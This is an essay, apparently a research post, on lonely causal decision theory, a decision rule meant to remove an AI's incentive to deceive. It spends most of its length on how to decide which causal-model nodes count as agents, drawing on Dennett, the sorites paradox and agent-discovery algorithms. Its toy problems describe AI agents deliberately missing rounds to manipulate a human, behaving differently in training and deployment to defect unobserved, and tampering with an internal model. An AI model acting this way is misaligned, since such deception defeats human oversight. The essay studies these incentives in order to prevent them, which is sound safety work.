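# Graded agency and the threshold for treating a node in a causal model as an agent

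## The decision rule that needs a list of agents

Lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, is a decision rule for AI systems. A system following it would choose its actions as if they could not affect any other agent's decisions. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) proposed the rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as a way to remove a system's reasons for deceiving people. If the system gives no weight to its effect on their decisions, it gains nothing by misleading them.

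The decision rule needs a causal model in which someone has already marked which nodes are agents. Each node is either marked or unmarked, but agency seems to come in degrees. A thermostat has perhaps a trace of it, a chess program more, and a person a great deal. So anyone who wants to use the rule has to say how much agency a node needs to be marked as an agent, and how to treat nodes just above or below that threshold.

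### Causal models and causal decision theory

A causal model is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect, with a probability rule for each node given its direct causes. In a story philosophers call the smoking lesion, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In many tellings, and contrary to medical fact, smoking itself does not cause cancer. In a model of this version, the three nodes are whether a person has the lesion, whether they smoke, and whether they get cancer. Arrows run from lesion to smoking and from lesion to cancer, but not from smoking to cancer.

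Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 40% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Then 25% of smokers get cancer, compared with about 12% of non-smokers.

An intervention is a change that someone imposes on one node from outside. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the standard method, which replaces the equation that normally sets the variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model alone. If everyone is forced to smoke, a fifth of people still have the lesion, because the lesion lies upstream of smoking, and the cancer rate is 16%. The rate is also 16% if everyone is forbidden to smoke. The observed gap between 25% and 12% only reflected who had the lesion.

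Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an act with probabilities of this interventional kind, which the notation "do" signals:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and u is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the decision-maker prefers. The act with the highest total wins. If smoking has utility 1 and cancer −100, smoking scores 1 − 16 = −15 and abstaining scores −16, so a CDT agent smokes. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, uses the ordinary conditional probabilities. It scores smoking at −24 and abstaining at roughly −12, so an agent following it abstains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* argues for CDT on the grounds that a good decision aims at good outcomes and not at mere signs of them. Philosophers still argue about this, but LCDT does not depend on which theory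 is right. Shimi and Hubinger say they started from CDT mainly because causal graphs are convenient to experiment with.

### Severing the links

An LCDT agent edits the graph before it does the sum:

1. Take the causal model that a CDT agent would use.
2. Find every agent node, meaning a node marked in the model as the decision of an agent. The system's own later decisions count among them.
3. On every path from the present decision to an agent node, sever the last link, the arrow that enters the agent node.
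4. Give each of those nodes a fixed distribution, by averaging its behaviour over a prior (a fixed guess) about what the system itself will do.
5. Score the acts as CDT would, on the edited graph.

Shimi and Hubinger concede that such a system could not even ask a person to open a door for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open door is worth 10 to the system and asking subtracts 1. The person opens the door 90% of the time when asked and 10% of the time otherwise. For a CDT agent, asking has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8 and silence has an expected value of 1, so it asks.

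An LCDT agent severs the arrow from the request to the person. If q(a) is the prior probability of its own act a, the person's decision h gets the distribution

P*(h) = Σ q(a) × P(h | do(a))

If the prior probability of asking is 0.5, the person opens the door with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the system does. Asking then scores 5 − 1 = 4 and silence scores 5, so the system stays silent. A different prior would change both scores by the same amount and wouldn't affect the choice.

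Shimi and Hubinger say the prior does matter when the system can affect some later node by a path with no agent on it and another agent downstream of the system also affects that node. Suppose the door has a latch that the system can release by itself at a penalty of 3, and the person's decision to push doesn't depend on the latch. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the person is more than 30% likely to push. A prior of one half on asking makes that likelihood 50%, so the system releases the latch, but a prior of one tenth makes it 18%, so the system doesn't. Shimi and Hubinger admit they don't know how a system should compute this prior. Koen Holtman, who works on related designs, commented on the post that they also leave open whether the prior may take earlier events into account. He suggested treating that as a setting to tune.

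The rule severs these causal chains only when the system makes a decision. Between decisions, the system can still learn accurately that people respond to requests. Hubinger explained in the comments that the system should know the chains exist but not care about them.

LCDT also lets a system count influence that bypasses an agent's choice. One commenter imagined a system that swaps the wiring of two buttons before a person presses one. The system treats the person's choice as unchanged, but that choice now has the other button's consequences, and the system can take them into account under LCDT. LCDT's proposers replied that this would be open misbehaviour, not deception, because the system would have no reason to hide the wiring.

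### What the rule does on test problems

Shimi and Hubinger try the rule on a set of small decision problems. Some check that a system can still do useful work, and others give it an incentive to deceive. Iterated Imitation is one of the latter. The system plays n rounds and tries to take the same action as a human in each. In the first n − 1 rounds, it knows in advance what the human will do, and a match earns a reward of 1. In the last round, a match earns a reward of 2n and a miss earns nothing. The human normally acts at random in the last round, but if the system has missed every earlier round, the human copies its action.

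Matching the human in every early round scores n − 1, and the last round adds n on average (half of 2n), for a total of 2n − 1. Deliberately missing every early round scores nothing until the last round, which then gives a certain 2n. With ten rounds, the totals are 19 and 20, so a CDT agent misses the first nine rounds on purpose to control the human in the tenth. LCDT cuts the arrows from each of the system's actions to the human's last action and to the system's own later choices. A deliberate miss in round one then loses 1 and gains nothing, so the system matches the human whenever it can and treats the last round as a coin toss.

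Another problem comes closer to the worry about real systems. The system can't tell whether it is at one of N training points, where an overseer watches, or at one of M deployment points, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the system on to the next point with no memory of the last, and cooperating all the way through earns nothing. A CDT agent sometimes holds back, for a chance at the larger prize. (For one point of each kind the post gives a one-in-three chance of defecting, which is the answer to the older puzzle behind this one, the absent-minded driver. With the payoffs as stated, defecting with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at p = 5/8. The system still holds back some of the time.)

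An LCDT agent cuts the link from its decision to the overseer, so it thinks its choice makes no difference at the training points. At the deployment points, it gains by defecting. Since it can't tell training from deployment, it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this because the overseer then sees the defection in training.

LCDT has a drawback when a human has to approve the system's choice. The system picks one of two actions and receives an approval of 1 for the one the human wants and 0 for the other. If the human issues the approval, LCDT cuts the arrow to the human, so both actions score the same and the system is indifferent between them, even if it knows which one the human wants. If the approval comes from a direct comparison between the system's output and the wanted action, there is no agent between the action and the approval, and an LCDT agent picks correctly, as a CDT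 agent would. Holtman drew the same contrast for systems that learn from reward. When the reward comes straight from a person, an LCDT agent rates every policy equally. When it comes from a sensor and software that nobody has marked as agents, the system may perform well, and it also loses much of its incentive to manipulate any bystanders who are marked as agents.

For this reason Shimi and Hubinger see the rule's main use in imitation. If a human takes one action a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time, and the system earns 1 for a match, the system has no causal link to the human for the rule to cut, and it picks the more likely action. In the ambitious version, the system imitates HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. A CDT agent that can modify itself has a reason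 to tamper with its internal model of HCH so that the model always gives the same easily predicted answer, but an LCDT agent sees no gain in doing so.

### Why its authors call it myopia

Researchers had earlier looked for safety in short-sighted systems, which optimize only for the present step. Such a system should never give something up now for a later gain, and deception looks like that kind of trade. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger found gaps in this idea. Their test case is a button that gives a reward of 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. A myopic system ought to press it. But if the penalty instead falls on every step after the thousandth, and the system is unsure which step it is at, it does not press once it puts more than a 10% chance on being past the thousandth. It is still optimizing only for the present step. A system unsure whether it is in training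 or in deployment could behave well for the same reason. Xu and Hubinger asked for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that never reasons this way.

An LCDT system is short-sighted about its influence through agents rather than about time. It can start building a factory that pays off years later, as long as no agent is on the causal path from the act to the payoff. One commenter thought "myopia" was a misleading name for this, and Shimi and Hubinger's side suggested "selective myopia" instead. Shimi and Hubinger restricted influence through agents, which is broader than deception but easier to define, because they had no definition of deception precise enough to forbid it directly.

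In return, LCDT is meant to offer a kind of transparency. Hubinger's formula in the comments was "(defects in deployment) iff (defects in training)", where "iff" means "if and only if". A developer could then adjust the system until it behaved well in training and expect it to keep doing so. A commenter objected that an LCDT system might delete itself to free disk space, since it ignores the effect on its future self. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that the system would also do it in training, where the developer would see it and correct it. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and I think the worry is fair on its face. A system that will accept any harm caused through agents for a tiny gain elsewhere may be very hard to train to behave well at all.

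People still discuss the rule, apparently in its original form. In *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Arun mentions LCDT models as one possible remedy for forecasts that come true because an AI made them, but adds that such models have their own problems and would need some modification for that use.

### Where the marks come from

In the test problems, Shimi and Hubinger draw the agents' decisions as red rectangles and assume that the system's model includes these marks. They say that without correct marks "all its guarantees disappear". If the model depicted a person as many small parts, none of them an agent, the system would be free to deceive that person.

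Holtman expected agent nodes to be easy to identify in a hand-written model of a game and hard to identify in an opaque model produced by machine learning, but he thought that even imperfect marking would suppress some manipulation. This is compatible with the more severe view. A single missed agent, one left unmarked, breaks a guarantee about all agents, but the severed links to the other agents still suppress manipulation. The opposite error is a false agent, a non-agent marked as an agent, which makes the system less useful because it ignores influence it really has.

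The approval problem shows how much a system's behavior can depend on whether a single node is marked as an agent. Suppose a program trained to reproduce the human's verdicts replaces the human. If the program counts as an agent, the system is indifferent between its options. Otherwise, the system works normally and has every reason to exploit the program's mistakes. Imitating HCH raises a similar difficulty, as noted in the comments. A test broad enough to mark people as agents would seem to mark a faithful simulation of them too, and the system would then ignore its influence on the simulation it is supposed to be adjusting. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the system could simulate agents by non-agentic means, but acknowledged that doing so efficiently might be impossible.

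Other designs also need a list, though not always of agents. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats some variables as "delicate", and its system must not use them as a means to an end. In its example, a person stands on the short path beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the water and takes the short path, while the modified system goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified system does take the short path. A designer can call a variable delicate because the system ought to leave it alone, whereas LCDT needs a list of which nodes are agents, and that sounds like a question of fact.

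LCDT either keeps an arrow into a node or cuts it, so a node that is somewhat agent-like gets the same treatment as a person or the same treatment as a rock. Shimi and Hubinger considered one adjustable version, LCDT[N], which cuts influence only after it has passed through N agent nodes, so that N = 0 is LCDT and very large N approaches CDT. But N counts the agents along a path, not how agent-like each one is, and the deception in Iterated Imitation comes back even at N = 1. Anyone who starts from a graded measure of agency therefore has to pick a score at which the system ignores its influence on a node entirely.

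## What it means for agency to come in degrees

Someone who calls one thing "more of an agent" than another may mean that it has more of whatever makes something an agent, such as flexibility or foresight. They may instead mean that they are more confident that it is an agent at all, or that its behaviour gives stronger evidence of a goal. A threshold for agency is a minimum amount of those qualities in the first case, a minimum level of confidence in the second, and a minimum strength of evidence in the third.

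A bacterium near some sugar shows how the three can differ. It swims in short runs and tends to end up where there is more sugar. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of its runs go towards the sugar, when random swimming would give 50%. Each run towards the sugar multiplies the odds that it is seeking sugar, rather than swimming at random, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each run away multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A single run is therefore weak evidence. But after a typical thousand runs, with 600 towards and 400 away, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or about 560 million. An observer who began undecided is now practically certain that the bacterium is seeking sugar. The bacterium itself hasn't changed. It still has one narrow goal and few means of pursuing it, so if it is an agent, it is a weak one.

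Researchers have proposed scores for causal models that differ in the same way. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduced maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better than chance one can predict a node by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. They interpret the score as an amount of evidence for goal-directed over random behaviour, and contrast it with an earlier method that yields a probability that a system is an agent rather than a mere device. Neither number is obviously an amount of agency. MacDermott and colleagues can treat theirs as one because they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than behaving in a way that can be predicted well enough by ascribing them.

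### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores those details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. It lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, people have to use the physical stance to predict what it will do.

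Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, they might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook and it "wants" to keep the rook. The method works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. Dennett extends it to clams, and even to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants the best way to ground.

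If correct prediction were enough, the intentional stance could cover everything. We could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds nothing to this prediction, since we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives predictions that we have no other practical way to get.

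The thermostat is close to the bottom of Dennett's range. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he thinks they have little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is about heat in particular. He then imagines improving it step by step, so that it can see occupants shivering, hear their complaints, use geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do unchanged, and its inner states are more definitely about this room and its temperature.

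Dennett's view is gradualist. He finds "no magic moment" at which a mechanism becomes something that really represents the world. People differ from thermostats in degree, but he adds that the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat tells you very little about a person.

Dennett holds that anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter, so he doesn't conclude that agency is up to the observer. Robert Nozick raised the case of Martians who predict every human movement from physics alone, without needing to mention beliefs. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market, and the Martians' physics doesn't show what these have in common.

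In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this kind of objectivity is not enough, because a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. I think this is compatible with Dennett's view, because how well a stated hypothesis predicts the mouse's behavior is a matter of fact, even though the observer decides which hypotheses to try.

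Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter condition for agency. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food is justified because it unifies them. A thermostat does badly on this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The test still allows agency to come in degrees, since a system can have more or fewer ways of reaching the same end.

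### The view that there is a fact about reasons

Many philosophers would say that Dennett confuses agency with the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out what it calls the standard theory, on which an event is an intentional action only if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who think a system has beliefs and desires only if it has inner states with the right content, even if ascribing them predicts its behavior well.

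The best argument for a view of this kind comes from Donald Davidson. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her rich uncle. She is fond of him and also hopes to inherit. Either motive would make the visit rational and predictable, but perhaps only one of them moved her. If so, successfully predicting the visit doesn't settle which motive she acted on, and the obvious suggestion is that she acted on the one that caused the visit.

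*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives an example that raises a similar problem for purely statistical tests. One person falls off a cliff and another dives into the sea. Their movements are almost the same except for a split second, but only the dive is an action.

A follower of Dennett can reply that the rival descriptions do predict different things in other circumstances, such as whether she would still visit if the uncle lost his money, or whether the diver would still jump if the tide were out. I think this is a good reply, but it moves the test from what a system did to what it would do in situations that may never arise. A score based on a single situation contains no information about those.

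Realism would suit LCDT well if it came with a usable test, because the list of agents would then be a matter of fact. But realists disagree about the test. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the right mental states, which would exclude all other animals. Others ascribe such states to animals when doing so best explains their behaviour, so they must judge how good the explanation is.

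Realists can also accept that simpler things act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder version, on which the standard theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. Its entry on action similarly distinguishes a fire from ants building a nest, and both from a person knitting a sweater. This picture has a few distinct levels, whereas Dennett's is continuous.

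### What can vary, and whether it fits on one scale

Pacherie argues in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from deliberate human action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues start from the living cell and set three conditions for minimal agency.

An agent must set itself apart as an individual, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them. An agent must also be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A gliding bird meets this condition even though the wind carries it, because it controls where it goes with small wing movements. Finally, an agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a norm of its own, which in the simplest case is staying alive. Planets don't meet this condition, because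 they can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

Barandiaran and his co-authors give yes-or-no verdicts on whether something is an agent. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient passes all three of their tests. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body but fails because it follows no norm. A kitten gets the warmth it needs when its mother pulls it close, but it fails because the mother is the one acting. Even so, they allow that a norm can be present more strongly or more weakly, and they describe large differences in what agents can do. A bacterium registers only that a concentration is rising or falling and has no notion of its own place in space. Honeybees may get home by moving so that they see a remembered sequence of views again, while people can reason about space and time using symbols.

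Together, these accounts describe at least four things that can vary: individuality, flexibility, the range of goals, and how far a system's activity sustains it. The ratings below are rough, and Barandiaran and colleagues judge only one of these cases themselves, the bacterium.

| Case | Individual on its own account | Flexibility | Range of goals | Keeps itself going | Value of the intentional stance |
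| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | Very low | One | No | Slight |
| Bacterium | Yes | Low | Very few | Yes | Moderate |
| Sleepwalker | Yes | Low while asleep | Few while asleep | The body does; the walking doesn't help | Moderate |
| Firm | Partly | High | Many | Yes, through its staff | High |
| Chess program | No | High, within chess | One | No | High |

The chess program is one of Dennett's best examples, but it fails the test for minimal agency because its standard of success comes from outside the program. The thermostat fails for the same reason. Barandiaran and his co-authors say that researchers should not treat systems that satisfy only external norms as models of agency.

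A sleepwalker is harder to classify. The paper's nearest case is the tremor, but a sleepwalker who steps round a chair and opens a door is doing something more organised than trembling. A philosopher who requires an intention behind every action may still deny that this is an action. The case matters for causal models because a node stands for one decision, not a whole person, so the same person's node might count as an agent when they are awake but not when they are sleepwalking.

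Barandiaran and his co-authors leave open whether collectives can be agents, although they allow that a network of social habits could in principle meet their definition. Other people give a firm its legal identity, but the firm also replaces staff who leave and defends its market. A rival can often predict the firm's prices by asking what would be profitable for it, without knowing who works there.

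I don't see how to put all of this on one scale. The chess program is more flexible than the bacterium but less able to maintain itself, and neither account gives a way to weigh flexibility against self-maintenance. Colours raise the same problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, we may be unable to say which is redder.

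Anyone who wants a single score therefore has to weight the features or drop some of them. For LCDT, dropping self-maintenance is reasonable. The rule is meant to remove the gain from misleading others, and a system can mislead anything that acts on information in pursuit of a goal. A chess program, for example, can fall into a trap even though it does nothing to maintain itself. This favours a score based on prediction for LCDT, even if such a score would be a poor definition of agency in biology.

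### The sorites argument for "agent"

A single score would rank the nodes, but it wouldn't set the threshold for counting a node as an agent. The same difficulty arises in the sorites paradox, which is usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and named after the Greek word for a heap. In the paradox, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap.

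The argument requires a series in which neighbours differ only slightly, but the word clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. Dennett's improved thermostats are one example. In a series of a thousand devices, device 1 is an ordinary thermostat, each later device adds one small part or rule to the one before, and device 1,000 runs a household as well as a human housekeeper.

1. Device 1 is not an agent.
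2. If device 1 is not an agent, then device 2 is not an agent.
3. If device 2 is not an agent, then device 3 is not an agent. (The same premise follows for every later pair.)
4. Therefore, device 1,000 is not an agent.

Someone who considers a thermostat a very minor agent will reject the first premise, but then the series can start with the lectern. The "if" premises are plausible because one more sensor hardly seems enough to turn a non-agent into an agent. The rest of the argument repeats the same simple inference 999 times. The argument also works in reverse, since if device 1,000 is an agent and removing one part never turns an agent into a non-agent, then the thermostat is an agent too. A designer who used this reasoning to mark nodes as agents could end up marking no machines, however capable, or marking every thermostat.

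Each device in this series can have at least as much of every feature of agency as the one before, so comparing them doesn't require trading one feature against another. The problem therefore remains even though agency has several dimensions.

### Which answers a decision rule can use

Epistemicists think that one of the "if" premises is false. They think some device is the first agent, but we can't find out which. Timothy Williamson argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody can know all of that use or how it fixes the boundary. On his account, we can know that a device is an agent only if its close neighbours are agents too, so anyone who correctly classifies a device at the boundary does so by luck.

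This keeps ordinary logic intact, but a designer can't place a threshold at a point nobody can find. The designer could at most assign probabilities to where the boundary might be, and the resulting score would measure confidence that a node is an agent.

Other philosophers think that the devices in the middle are borderline cases, with no settled answer about whether they are agents. Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making "agent" precise. On their view, a device is definitely an agent if it counts as one on all of them, and definitely not an agent if it counts as one on none. There is a first agent on each of them, so it is true that there is a first agent, even though it isn't true of any particular device that it is the first.

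Degree theorists say that the truth of "device n is not an agent" falls gradually from 1 to 0 as n increases. If it falls in 999 equal steps, then by a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, each premise of the form "if device n is not an agent, then device n + 1 is not an agent" is about 0.999 true. That would explain why every premise seems true even though the conclusion is false.

Supervaluationists have trouble saying where the borderline cases begin, and degree theorists have trouble justifying their numbers. I still find it plausible that some devices are neither clearly agents nor clearly non-agents. Dennett similarly says that there may be no fact about exactly what confused or self-deceived people believe, and that the absence of such a fact can itself be an objective fact. LCDT, however, has to classify every node as either an agent or not an agent.

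The remaining option is to stipulate a boundary. Frege and Russell saw vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would not have, and Quine thought that removing vague terms justified some disruption to ordinary speech. A designer can make one word precise and leave the rest of the language alone. Legislators set an age of majority without claiming that anyone matures overnight. Similarly, a designer can define "agent", for the purpose of marking a causal model, as any node that scores at or above a certain number. The everyday word stays as vague as before, but under the stipulated definition one "if" premise is false, and everyone knows which one.

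LCDT can use this answer because it classifies every node as either an agent or not. The designer should still choose a threshold that fits the clear cases, such as counting an alert adult as an agent but not a lectern. Facts about agency don't determine which of the remaining thresholds to use, so the designer has to weigh the harm of missing an agent against the harm of treating a non-agent as one. This makes LCDT's list of agents more like the designer's list of "delicate" variables in path-specific objectives.

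Stipulating a threshold also can't fix a score that ranks systems in the wrong order. If a thermostat scores higher than a person, any threshold that classifies the person as an agent will also classify the thermostat as one.

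## Two earlier tests: adaptation to change and comparison with a device

Before MEG, researchers had proposed two formal tests that could determine which nodes LCDT should mark as agents. One checks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and gives a yes or no answer. The other compares two explanations of what a system did, and gives a probability that the system is an agent. The tests can disagree, for example about a Go program.

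### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system takes each action, given what it observes. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that has found its most profitable price would probably change it on learning that customers had become more sensitive to price.

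An ordinary causal model doesn't contain enough information to apply this definition. It has a node for the firm's price, but the definition is about how the firm's pricing rule depends on the customers' rule for responding to prices. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every node a mechanism variable, which fixes how that node depends on its direct causes. In a situation that repeats many times, with a system that learns between rounds, setting an ordinary node means interfering in a single round, after the system has settled on its policy. Setting a mechanism variable means changing the rules for every round, so the system has time to detect the change and adjust.

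In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (node D), ends up on one of the outer squares (node X), and either gets cheese or doesn't (node U, worth 1 or 0). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

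The first of two algorithms draws the arrows by experiment:

1. Pick two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed. Mechanism variables count as variables here.
2. Set W to one value and then to another. If the distribution of V differs, draw an arrow from W to V.
3. Repeat this for every ordered pair and for every way of fixing the other variables. A single difference is enough for an arrow.
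4. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one node W to the mechanism of another node V. Label it "terminal" if V's mechanism still responds when the nodes directly after W ignore W, but stops responding when the nodes directly after V ignore V.

The two conditions in step 4 distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. If V's mechanism still responds when W has no further effects, W matters to the agent for its own sake. If the response disappears once V has no effects, V was adapting because of its effects.

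The second algorithm uses this graph to identify the agents. For each terminal arrow, it labels the node at the head a decision and the node at the tail a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent, and labels every other node a chance node.

In the mouse example, suppose the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. Going left now gets the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that knows about the change switches to left, and the algorithm draws an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Nothing comes after U, so the first condition for a terminal arrow holds. To check the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, perhaps by carrying it to a random square. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when that probability changes, so the arrow is terminal,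 which makes D a decision and U its utility.

The mouse also responds to the ice. If the chance of going the chosen way drops from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse does better by choosing the side away from the cheese. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice. The arrow from the mechanism of X is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese.

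Even a perfectly rational mouse doesn't respond to every change. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse keeps going right. Its best choice changes only when one of the two probabilities crosses one half. An experimenter who tried only mild changes would therefore fail to recognise the mouse as an agent.

### When the algorithms get the agents right

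Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct graph under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make a node follow any deterministic rule, and the agents must be able to learn about the change. Every agent must then respond with its best available policy and break ties in a fixed order, so that it switches policies only for a reason. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. Each agent must have its own separate utility, which its own decision can affect.

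The last assumption fails in some ordinary situations. When a person and a robot share a utility, the algorithm treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent. This would be harmless under LCDT, which requires identifying only which nodes are agents, not which agent each node belongs to. A more serious failure is that the algorithm can miss an agent. In one of the paper's examples, a first agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The algorithm marks the first agent's decision as a chance node.

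People pass the test because they usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. A thermostat by itself fails. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it is frozen.

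This verdict on finished policies is awkward for LCDT, because a node for the output of a frozen AI system may not be marked as an agent even though the system is very capable and easy to mislead. A frozen system that can read about a change and respond to it should pass the test for the same reason that a person does, so the result depends on whether the experimenter found a way to inform the system.

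The result also depends on which nodes the model includes. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues consider a model with three nodes: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. The blueprint is classified as a decision. If the modeller leaves the blueprint out, the thermometer is classified as a decision instead, because people would have built a different one for a different temperature scale. They find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But an LCDT system using the smaller model would ignore its own influence on the thermometer.

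### Deciding whether behaviour has changed

The algorithm draws an arrow whenever two distributions differ at all. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many rounds. With a finite number, someone has to decide how large a difference must be to justify an arrow.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran experiments that show the difficulty. They put trained systems in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. One system had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which end had the pill. In such mazes, it reached the pill about 99% of the time. The researchers then placed the pill at random, independently of the floor. The system went left with probability 0.536 when the pill was on the left and 0.527 when it was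 on the right. A second system, trained on every combination of floor and pill position, went to the pill with probability 0.996 on either side.

The second system clearly responds to the pill. The first appears to follow the floor, but 0.536 and 0.527 aren't equal, and an algorithm that counted any difference would classify it as responding to the pill too. Déletang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs, so the gap of 0.009 could easily be noise. The same statistical problem arises when changing a mechanism variable, although that is a different intervention from moving a visible pill in a single run.

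Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much data the experimenter collects. A short calculation, which is in neither paper, shows why. Suppose a system goes left half the time, and an experimenter watches 1,000 rounds before a change in the rules and 1,000 after it. At the conventional 5% significance level, the two rates must differ by about 4.4 percentage points to count as different. If the system's true rate moves from 50% to 51%, the experimenter will detect the shift only about 7% of the time, and will otherwise class the system as a non-agent. With a million rounds on each side, a gap of 0.14 points is enough, so the experimenter will detect the same shift almost every time and class the system as an agent.

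Noise can also cause errors. A chance difference in step 2 adds a spurious arrow, which may lead to a false agent. If a chance response appears in step 4 after V has lost its effects, a real agent's arrow loses its terminal label, and the test may miss the agent. In twenty independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one spurious difference is 64%. A stricter significance level would reduce these errors but cause the test to miss more systems that adapt only a little.

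Unlimited data would remove the noise, but then a system that moves from 50% to 51% would pass the test just as a mouse that switches completely does. The test therefore doesn't measure agency in any sense in which it could come in degrees. We could score nodes by how much they adapt, but that score would need its own threshold before LCDT could use it.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a comment on an Alignment Forum post by zac_kenton that the work's main value is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist is "almost irrelevant" to that. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a designer who wants to build an LCDT system still needs a practical way to determine which nodes to mark as agents.

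Another response to limited data is to report a probability, as Déletang and colleagues do in an experiment with two systems, one red and one blue. The systems step left or right together, and one leads while the other usually copies it. The researchers start with even odds on which one leads, then force red to step left. If blue also steps left, the probability that blue is the leader falls to 0.361. If blue steps right, it rises to 0.823.

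### Agent or device?

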